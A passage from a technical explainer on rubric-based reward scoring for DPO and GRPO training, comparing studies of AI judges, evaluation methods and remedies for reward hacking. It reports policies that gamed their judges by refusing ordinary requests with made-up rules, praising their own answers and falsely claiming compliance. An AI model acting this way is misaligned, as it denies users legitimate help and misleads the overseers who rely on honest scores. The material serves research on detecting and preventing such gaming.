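The researchers then gave the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that gpt-oss-120b had written for each prompt. They measured agreement between the two judges on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before the judge's special training, and from 87.8 to 89.7 after it. Policies trained with the improved judge still gamed it.

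Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, provided they had first learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning:

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, no access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
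| 8 billion, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

A judge's rate of agreement with gpt-oss-120b was a poor predictor of how highly gpt-oss-120b scored that judge's policies. The judge in the last row agreed with it the least often of any in the table, yet its policies earned high scores.

The researchers read roughly 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to fool both judges. It consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusals with rules it had made up, and praised its own responses. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this behaviour, but the judge still gave the answers high scores.

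The method also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, GPT-4.1 scored the policy at 89.6%, which put this small model above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the harder technical prompts in the benchmark's other part, the policy scored only 39.1%. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again by misleading the judge.

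A stronger judge can therefore fail as a reference measure, because it misses gaming when it shares the weakness that the policy has found. A small judge trained to imitate it may learn its weaknesses as well as its standards. In this experiment, reading roughly 100 answers was more informative than any of the scores.

The scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policies rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies needed long exploration to find the strategy. One round of DPO is much less likely to find it, because a few sampled answers from an ordinary chat model would rarely contain such an elaborate refusal. Many rounds with the same judge would give the model more chances to find it. The other two starting models scored much lower on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model.

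### When gaming begins

A judge usually has several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time. Their proxy score was:

proxy score = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if an answer had the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and self-praise. For each feature, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health. They counted gaming as starting at the step where the proxy score had clearly diverged from the ordinary score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

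Gaming appeared in six of the eight settings. The policy never took up blessings on the instruction prompts or the fixed format on the health prompts, perhaps because it rarely produced them there. In the other settings, the starting point varied widely:

| Prompts | Planted feature | Gaming begins at step | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
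| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how a feature relates to good answers before gaming starts. If self-praise appears in 20% of successful answers (odds of 0.25) and 30% of unsuccessful ones (odds of 0.43), the ratio is 0.58. The policy found features with a low ratio much later, possibly because training for quality at first discourages a feature that appears mostly in bad answers, while one common in good answers spreads with them. Six runs are too few to establish an exact relationship, but the order in which the policy found the features stayed similar when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

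Growth was usually fast once it began, even when it began late. In five of the six settings, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of starting to rise. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Gaming also harmed the skills the training was meant to improve. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after learning to praise itself. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge decides the winner, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, slightly above the starting model's 10.3.

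The planted bonus was large and perfectly consistent, so a real bias would probably take longer to have the same effect. Short experiments that show no gaming are therefore hard to interpret. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers compared its estimates with an answer key throughout online training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign of gaming. A second judge also gave too little credit, by 0.09 to 0.13. The result is encouraging for questions with checkable answers, but gaming began only after step 100 in four of the six planted-bias runs where it occurred.

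## Testing whether quality rose or only the score

Developers need several tests to tell whether training improved the policy, because each test misses something. In every test, the trained policy and the starting model should answer the same new prompts under the same conditions.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that a program checks | Whether answers follow exact rules or reach the right result | Clarity, tone and anything else without an exact rule |
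| A judge from another model family | Gains that depend on the training judge's own errors | Weaknesses that both judges share |
| A judge without the rubric | Harm to qualities that the rubric left out | The judge's own biases, such as a preference for length |
| Control for length and style | Gains that come from longer or more heavily formatted answers | Habits that the control does not measure, such as self-praise |
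| Blind comparison by people | Whether readers prefer the new answers | Small differences, and errors that the raters cannot spot |
| Reading samples | Habits that nobody thought to measure | Habits too rare to appear in the sample |

### Running the tests

IFEval, the set of prompts with program-checked rules, has a strict and a loose version of each result. The strict version checks the answer as written. The loose version also accepts an answer that passes without its first line, its last line or its bold and italic marks. If the loose result rises more than the strict one, the policy may have started adding introductions or closing remarks that break the rules.

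Small gains on such a test may be chance. Suppose training improves the outcome on 36 of IFEval's 541 prompts and worsens it on 24, for a net gain of 12 prompts, or 2.2 percentage points. If each of those 60 changes were a coin toss, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. Training a second policy from a different random start also helps, because results vary between runs.

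A judge from another model family can show when to stop training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The training judge's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from step 100. However, once a judge has helped to choose a checkpoint, its scores are no longer an independent test of that checkpoint. A judge from another family can also be fooled, as GPT-4.1 was by the invented refusals, and removing the rubric can reverse a judge's verdict, as it did in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

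To control for style, benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval estimate how much it affects the verdicts and then remove that effect. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = effect of the model + effect of style × difference in style

Suppose a policy wins 62% of comparisons, a log-odds of 0.49, and its longer answers account for 0.40 of that. With answers of equal length, the log-odds would be 0.09, a win rate of 52%. This correction for length can go too far if an answer is longer because it contains an explanation the reader needs.

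The main difficulty with human raters is collecting enough comparisons. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2026) compared policies they had trained with DPO on human preferences by adjusting different layers of the model. They hid which policy wrote each answer, randomised the order, allowed ties and repeated some comparisons to check raters' consistency. For one model, three raters cast 360 votes on 120 prompts: 114 for the first policy, 146 for the second and 100 ties. The second policy led by 8.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 2.8 points behind to 20.3 points ahead. Halving the width of that interval would take about 480 prompts.

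The three researchers rated the answers themselves, using Chinese translations. GPT-5.5 matched their majority verdict on 49% of prompts for one model and 66% for the other. The project gives another reason to leave the DPO loss out of the procedure. In one comparison, the policy with the lower loss on new pairs wrote answers that two AI judges judged worse.

Reading a few dozen answers is usually enough to find a common habit. If a habit appears in 10% of answers, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one answer with it. A habit that appears in 1% of answers needs a sample of about 300 for a similar chance. Reading the starting model's answers as well helps show whether the habit was there before training.

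### The checklist trial

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after DPO with labels from several scorers. Two of the scorers used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist, so the comparison separates the checklist's contribution from the judge's. IFEval here is the average of strict and loose results, counted by prompt and by rule:

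| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 48.4 |
| Same judge, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| Same judge, four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 50.3 |
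| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 46.4 |

The checklist labels gave better results than the same judge's other labels in every column. Supervised fine-tuning on the large model's answers made the policy worse on all of these tests, so copying that model does not explain the gain either. The FollowBench result of 72.6 for the four general qualities is doubtful. It should be the average of results at five levels of difficulty, but those average 70.1, and three of them are identical to the figures for the single overall score.

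The reward models' results were closer to the checklist's. Skywork's policy did slightly better than the checklist policy on Arena-Hard, and ArmoRM's came within a point of it on InFoBench. Controlling for style increased the checklist policy's gain on Arena-Hard from 3.3 to 5.6 points, so longer or more heavily formatted answers probably don't explain the gain.

The program-checked result is weaker than the average suggests. On the loose version of IFEval, the share of prompts on which the policy followed every rule rose from 75.0% to 77.3%. On the strict version, it rose from 72.5% to 72.6%, or by about one prompt. The policy trained on Skywork's labels improved slightly on the loose version, to 75.8%, but fell to 68.0% on the strict one. Both policies may have begun to put extra text or formatting around their answers, and the Skywork-trained policy may do so more often. The project's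 researchers warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise.

The larger gains came on InFoBench and FollowBench, where AI judges do much of the grading. InFoBench breaks each instruction into yes/no questions, much like a checklist, so a policy that had learned to look compliant to a checklist judge might also score well there. The FollowBench results are more encouraging. The share of prompts on which the policy met every constraint rose by 1.2 points with one constraint and by 7.4 points with five. On content constraints, which are hard to satisfy with formatting alone, the share rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, whereas training with Skywork lowered it to 52.8%.

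*OpenRubrics*, by a different group (Liu, Xu and colleagues), retested the released checklist policy and measured a gain on InFoBench from 76.0 to 81.5, close to the original six points. But on IFBench, a newer test of instruction-following, the policy scored 28.2, the same as the starting model. A policy the group trained with its own competing scorer, Rubric-RM, reached 30.3. The retest supports the gain on requirements that an AI judge checks, but gives no sign of a general improvement in following exact rules.

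The checklist project also started from Qwen2.5-7B before instruction training. The results were less consistent:

| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO with checklists | DPO with checklists, no programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 38.7 | 43.1 | 46.2 | – |
| InFoBench | 74.8 | 79.5 | 80.5 | – |
| FollowBench | 38.8 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.6 | 8.8 | 19.4 | 23.1 |
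| Arena-Hard, style controlled | 24.1 | 8.8 | 21.6 | 27.1 |

DPO improved instruction-following, but supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations did better on FollowBench. On Arena-Hard, DPO barely changed the raw score and lowered the style-controlled score. Removing the checking programs from the scorer improved results on both benchmarks, though the programs had helped when training started from the instruction-trained model. The benefit of the method, including the programs, therefore depends on the starting model.

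### The ReVeR trial

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses the same instruction-trained Qwen model. Its headline figure, a rise from 53.9 to 57.9 after DPO with ReVeR's scores, is an average that gives four benchmarks equal weight. The table shows the separate results, alongside those for GRPO and for the older scorer, Rubric-ARM:

| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style controlled | Average |
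|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.0 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| ReVeR, DPO | 81.7 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 57.9 |
| ReVeR, GRPO | 81.1 | 34.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| Rubric-ARM, DPO | 80.3 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 55.5 |
| Rubric-ARM, GRPO | 73.8 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

About nine tenths of the gain from DPO with ReVeR came from the three tests of instruction-following. The policy had been trained on this skill, since roughly three quarters of its training prompts came from a collection built for it. On Arena-Hard, which covers more general requests, the gain was only 1.3 points, or 1.7 with style controlled. There is good evidence that instruction-following improved, including a rise from 72.1% to 77.1% on the strict version of IFEval, but much weaker evidence that answers became more helpful in general.

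ReVeR's developers also found that, after DPO with ReVeR, 15 of the 541 IFEval answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, up from 10 before training, and two claimed to have followed the instructions, up from one. These changes are too small to suggest gaming. On MulDimIF, the policy's overall result rose by seven points, but it failed 10% of the rules about capital letters, up from 4%.

By contrast, the policy trained with GRPO on Rubric-ARM's scores gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, but only 2.5 with style controlled, and got much worse on IFEval and MulDimIF. It had learned to add favourable comments about its own answers. On IFEval, 133 answers ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these explicitly claimed compliance. On MulDimIF, 228 of 1,200 answers contained statements of compliance, up from 14. The policy also failed 63% of MulDimIF's rules about capital letters.

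Such a claim can break the rule it refers to. If a user asks for an answer entirely in lowercase, a closing line that begins with "All requirements met" makes the answer wrong. On the loose version of IFEval, the policy followed every rule on 75.4% of prompts, 12 points more than on the strict version, so many of its failures came from text or formatting around the answer. Such failures also have causes other than self-praise. A policy trained with GRPO on Rubric-RM's scores failed 34% of the rules about capital letters on MulDimIF, although it made only one explicit claim of compliance on IFEval.

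A developer going only by the raw Arena-Hard result would have chosen the Rubric-ARM policy trained with GRPO as the best in the table. But the program-checked tests show that its performance suffered, the style control shows that much of the gain depended on presentation, and the answers show what the policy had learned. Even the 2.5-point gain that remains after style control is uncertain, because controlling for length and formatting does not remove the effect of a persuasive claim.

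### DPO and GRPO with the same scorer

With Rubric-ARM as the scorer, DPO improved the average result and GRPO lowered it. This fits the argument that online training gives a policy more chances to find a judge's mistakes. But the count of habits omits the DPO policy trained with Rubric-ARM, so we can't tell from it whether that policy had also begun to claim compliance.

The gap between the loose and strict versions of IFEval gives an indirect clue:

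| Policy | Strict | Loose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.1 | 74.5 | 2.4 |
| ReVeR, DPO | 77.1 | 80.2 | 3.1 |
| ReVeR with further-trained rubric writer, DPO | 76.7 | 81.9 | 5.2 |
| Rubric-ARM, DPO | 73.9 | 79.5 | 5.6 |
| Rubric-ARM, GRPO | 63.4 | 75.4 | 12.0 |

The gap more than doubled after DPO with Rubric-ARM, so the policy was probably adding more text or formatting that broke the rules. The additions were not necessarily self-praise, because the policy in the third row had almost the same gap and none of its IFEval answers claimed to follow the rules.

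The two training methods also differed in more than the timing of the scores:

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| What Rubric-ARM compared | The policy's sampled answers with one another | Each sampled answer with the policy's most predictable answer |
| Limit on movement | β of 0.1 | KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001 |
| Extra reward for the chosen answer's probability | Weight of 0.2 | None |
| Learning rate | 0.0000008 | 0.000001 |
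| Length limit | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

The two limits on movement are not on the same scale, but the GRPO penalty was very weak. GRPO's use of the judge may also have encouraged escalation. Rubric-ARM compared each new answer with one the current policy produced by always choosing the most likely next word. If that answer already claimed compliance, a new answer might have needed a stronger claim to win. The ReVeR study trained each policy only once, so chance could also have contributed.

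An earlier experiment gives a good reason for caution. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, introduced Rubric-ARM and used it to train the same Qwen model with both methods. Two of them later developed ReVeR. In their earlier work, GRPO did not damage instruction-following:

| Test with Rubric-ARM as the scorer | Before training | DPO | GRPO |
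|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment: IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Earlier experiment: AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 47.1 | 56.2 |
| Earlier experiment: AlpacaEval, length controlled | 36.2 | 42.5 | 44.8 |
| ReVeR experiment: IFEval, strict | 72.1 | 73.9 | 63.4 |
| ReVeR experiment: Arena-Hard | 52.9 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| ReVeR experiment: Arena-Hard, style controlled | 53.1 | 53.4 | 55.6 |

The same scorer, method and starting model therefore led to a clear gain on IFEval in one experiment and a large fall in the other. The experiments share a pattern in the AI-judged results. GRPO beat DPO by 9.1 points on AlpacaEval and 8.5 on Arena-Hard, but the controls for length and style removed about three quarters of each lead, leaving 2.3 and 2.2 points.

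The scorer seems to have mattered at least as much as the training method. With ReVeR, GRPO and DPO produced similar averages, and neither policy explicitly claimed compliance more than twice on IFEval. ReVeR's judge can check exact rules with a program, so a claim of compliance cannot change the result.

The two experiments also show why a developer should test the starting model again. Xu and colleagues took the starting model's style-controlled Arena-Hard score, 42.8, from the checklist project. Their DPO policy scored 59.5, an apparent gain of 16.7 points. ReVeR's developers reported 53.1 for the same starting model, which would reduce that gain to 6.4. The two scores for this unchanged model differ by 10.3 points, more than most of the gains from training in this section.

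### Trials with human raters

Neither the checklist results nor the ReVeR results include human ratings of the trained policies. Few trials of this kind of training do, and the trained models have mostly been small. The most thorough example is Goel and colleagues' work on research plans, which used GRPO rather than DPO to train a model with 30 billion parameters, only three billion of them active at a time.

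Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed each goal and had 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of assessments, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. Each plan had a 750-word limit, so length is unlikely to explain the preference.

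The experts did not think the plans had improved in every way:

| Quality | How often experts favoured the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound and thorough | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Scores from Claude, the judge from another model family, had already indicated the last of these. During training, the model's own judge scored the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude's efficiency scores fell. The human verdict was closer to Claude's. Here the second judge detected a real fault that the training judge had missed, although training still improved the plans overall.

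When all three experts agreed about a goal, they favoured the trained model 31 times and the original twice. This adds little evidence beyond the 70%, because if each expert had independently chosen the trained model with 70% probability, 100 goals would produce about 34 unanimous wins and three unanimous losses. The experts seem to have agreed only weakly about which particular plans had improved.

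A panel of AI judges did not predict individual verdicts well either. Its Cohen's kappa with the experts' consensus was 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose the panel and the experts each favoured the trained model on 70% of goals. They would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.297 would put their actual agreement at about 70%. A panel that always voted for the trained model would agree with the experts just as often. Such judges can help to estimate an average difference between two models, but they are not reliable enough to decide which of two particular plans is better.

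DPO did worse in a smaller human trial, reported in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), of a tutor built from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ten annotators, all students or professors, preferred the version after supervised fine-tuning to the original in 67.6% of comparisons, but preferred the version after DPO to the supervised one in only 35.3%. DPO therefore seems to have undone some of the earlier improvement. As a judge, GPT-5 usually ranked its own answers above the DPO tutor's, but the annotators preferred the DPO tutor in 54.3% of comparisons with GPT-5.

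Automated scores for another tutor show why human ratings matter here. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), DPO raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a teaching rubric from 7.20 to 9.37. Human tutors scored 6.97 on the same rubric, lower than the model before DPO. Perhaps the model was already better than the human tutors, but the rubric may also have favoured the explicit, polished style of a language model. DPO also raised the estimated chance that a student would answer correctly from 43% to 65%, but that estimate came from another model, not from students.

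Some studies add a small human check to automated tests. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three non-experts compared 150 pairs of answers from a seven-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Four AI judges compared the same pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted the human and AI majorities separately. Separate counts are useful because combining the votes could hide a preference that only the AI judges shared.

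The self-rewarding experiment by Yuan and colleagues used a much larger model and more closely matches DPO on rubric-scored pairs, but the researchers who trained the model also rated its answers.

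## Reducing the gaming

Tests can reveal that a policy is gaming its score, but the right remedy depends on the cause. The rubric may leave out something important, the judge may have blind spots, or training may have gone on too long. Researchers have tried most of the remedies below only in online reinforcement learning. Those that change how the scorer grades an answer can still carry over to DPO, because the developer can apply them before building the pairs, but those that change the scoring from one training step to the next need adapting.

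### When the rubric misses what matters

In the Meta report *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe rubrics that reward the wrong kind of writing. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models judged each replacement against the original, with the pair shown in both orders. They preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used model-written rubrics, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

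Those rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so a replacement that summarised the whole paper scored higher than an original whose author had deliberately left things out.

The remedy is to treat expert writing as a known good answer and revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the expert wins. Each revision has three steps:

1. A model writes rubrics from the current instructions, and a judge uses them to score an expert's text and a model's text.
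2. Another model reads the average gap between the two scores and the cases where the model's text won.
3. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit keeps it from simply adding more criteria.

On five held-out papers, the AI text initially scored 4.2 points above the human text, but scored 2.76 points below it after the fifth revision of the rubrics. The new rubrics rewarded keeping to the section's purpose and leaving out needless detail. They also gave human authors a larger lead over GPT-5.6 on high-quality papers (1.39 points) than on low-quality ones (0.37), which suggests that the rubrics measure more than signs of human authorship.

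Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics. They learned a second set of rubrics from the trained policy's remaining faults, trained again on both sets, and kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6 graded the results on a scale where the expert's text scores 10:

| Rubrics | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 8.1 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
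| Second set | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| Third set, for testing only | 8.4 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

The first round raised the score on the rubrics used for training but introduced faults the starting model had not shown, which the second set of rubrics detected. A developer who had stopped after one round and looked only at the first row would have missed these faults.

Jason Weston, one of the researchers, claimed when announcing the work in September 2026 that it had solved the problem of "AI slop", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence consists of 38 blind comparisons with the untrained model, in which the researchers preferred the trained policy's sections of their own papers by 16 to 2 and its story continuations by 19 to 1. These results are unlikely to be due to chance, but the raters had worked on the method and may have recognised the style it produces.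 The trials also didn't include a policy trained on ordinary rubrics, so they don't show how much the expert-aligned rubrics contributed.

On Wikipedia sections, the policy's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect the training judge was too weak for this task. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13 to 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals, and semicolons became almost ten times as common. Adding a program that rewarded similarity to the human text in features like these cut the average sentence to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

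A developer could score DPO pairs with expert-aligned rubrics without changing the method. The main work is finding expert examples (52 were enough for the paper sections) and rerunning the judge after each revision. Using the expert texts as the chosen answers would be riskier, because the policy could learn to tell chosen answers from rejected ones by who wrote them. It is unclear how well rubrics that distinguish expert texts from model texts can rank two answers from the same policy, as on-policy DPO requires.

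### When the scorer cannot separate the best answers

In the ideal case, training raises the probability of the highest-scoring answers the most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that mistakes among these answers therefore do much more harm than mistakes among poor ones. The table applies their formula to three imaginary scorers. It gives the chance that the resulting policy's answer is better than a random answer from the starting model:

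| How the scorer ranks answers | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the right order | 65.7% | 90.0% |
| The worse half in reverse order | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| The better half in reverse order | 59.7% | 59.5% |

When β is small, a scorer that reverses the ranking of the worse half of the answers does almost no damage, because the policy hardly ever produces them. If the scorer reverses the ranking of the better half, lowering β to loosen the limit on the policy brings no benefit.

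The remedy is to write criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. The method collects 16 answers to each prompt from strong models, scores them with the current rubric and takes the top two. A model identifies what distinguishes those two and adds or sharpens criteria based on the differences. The method then ranks the answers again with the new rubric and repeats the process.

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base with several versions of the rubrics. The table gives win rates against a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the diverse pairs came from a wider group of strong models:

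| Source of the criteria | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four diverse pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so the policy may have learned GPT-4.1's particular preferences. HealthBench gives some independent support because doctors wrote its rubrics. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with criteria from the prompt alone to 0.351 with the four diverse pairs.

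The refined rubrics are ready before training, so a developer can use them for DPO. Refining them takes an extra 16 answers and several rubric-writing calls per prompt. The benefit may be smaller in a single round of DPO, though. If a developer pairs the best of eight answers with the worst, a scorer that confuses the top two still labels the pair correctly. Fine distinctions matter more in later rounds, when most of the policy's answers are good.

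More demanding criteria alone don't prevent gaming. *RubricHub* (2026) describes a collection of about 110,000 rubrics whose criteria were made more demanding to capture what makes an answer exceptional. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics from this collection in the runs where policies gamed both the judge and the rubric.

### When the scorer's blind spots are unknown

A developer can write test answers for a known weakness, such as a preference for length, but not for one nobody has thought of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses a reward model to search for that model's own mistakes, both good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high.

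To find a good answer with a low score, REFORM starts with a policy that has learned from the preferred answers. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that lowers the reward, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. The answer should still be good, because a good policy might have written each token. To find a bad answer with a high score, REFORM starts with a policy trained on reversed labels and picks tokens that raise the reward.

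Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer in a pair 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. If a new version of the preferred answer scores 0.2, the model ranks it below the rejected answer. REFORM adds the new version to the training data, labelled as better than the rejected answer, and retrains the reward model. It looks for such versions only in the 5% of pairs that the reward model separates most confidently, because earlier work suggests these pairs have a large influence on what the model learns.

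Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on two sets of preferences about helpfulness and safety. They padded answers, repeated harmful phrases, and misspelled or capitalised harmful words. On average, retraining made the reward models less sensitive to these changes without making them less accurate on ordinary pairs. Policies trained with the new scores, including those trained by DPO, kept their quality.

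REFORM was clearly better than simpler methods at finding good answers with low scores. But random edits and prompting for particular kinds of change were about as good as REFORM at finding bad answers with high scores, which are the errors that policies exploit, so a developer could start with these simpler methods. The search assumes that the steered answers remain good or bad as intended, so a sample is worth checking by hand.

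REFORM's full procedure requires a reward model that can score unfinished text and learn from new pairs. A prompted judge with a rubric can't be retrained unless the developer has access to its parameters, and grading every possible next token would take a lot of compute. A developer using DPO could use the basic idea by having a model write answers that seem to meet a criterion but don't, then revising the rubric or the judge's instructions when the judge passes them.

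Some blind spots appear only after the policy has changed. Ye and Benton (2026) train against a proxy until over-optimisation begins, collect new expert feedback on a small number of answers, update the proxy and repeat. The same cycle would fit between rounds of DPO, although the expert feedback would make each round more expensive.

### When the policy exploits a fixed scorer

If the same criteria are used at every training step, a shortcut that satisfies one of them keeps raising the score. For example, a tidy bulleted summary might satisfy "well organised" on every prompt, whatever it contains. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make such shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each step. They ignore the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt, so the scores remain comparable.

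Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 40 points. One gains all 40 on a single criterion, and the other gains 10 on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 20 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 20 and the second has a standard deviation of 10. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

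They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded answers to prompts from other data sets. The table gives its average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600:

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
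| 4 billion parameters, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge. It mainly slowed the decline after quality had peaked and had little effect on the peaks. The largest policy reached 67.5 on science without dropout, at about step 200. Stopping training then would have gained 17 points over its late average, compared with 7 from dropout. In the medical runs where the researchers tried it, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

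Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it improved results further for all three model sizes. But no form of dropout removes a bias that affects every criterion. If a claim of compliance makes the judge more lenient on every criterion, it will raise the score whichever criteria remain.

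DPO has no step-by-step score to vary, but a developer who has stored each criterion's score can recalculate a pair's label with different criteria left out. In the sky example, answer A wins whichever of the three criteria is dropped. In the earlier pair with averages of 75.5 and 78.2, answer B wins overall but loses if either the second or the third criterion is dropped. The developer could discard such a fragile pair or give it a soft label. This takes almost no extra computation, but Yang and colleagues tested only GRPO, so whether it helps with DPO is unknown.

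Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, instead try to reduce the grading errors that the policy can exploit. Their system trains models that answer questions about images. For a criterion with an exact answer, such as the time shown on a clock, an AI model extracts the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. A judge grades the remaining criteria without access to the image, since it might otherwise use the image to fill in a fact that the answer never stated.

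The system also marks some criteria as essential. An answer scores zero if it fails one of these or only partly meets two. If naming a college were essential in the college example, both answers would score zero and the developer would have no pair to train on.

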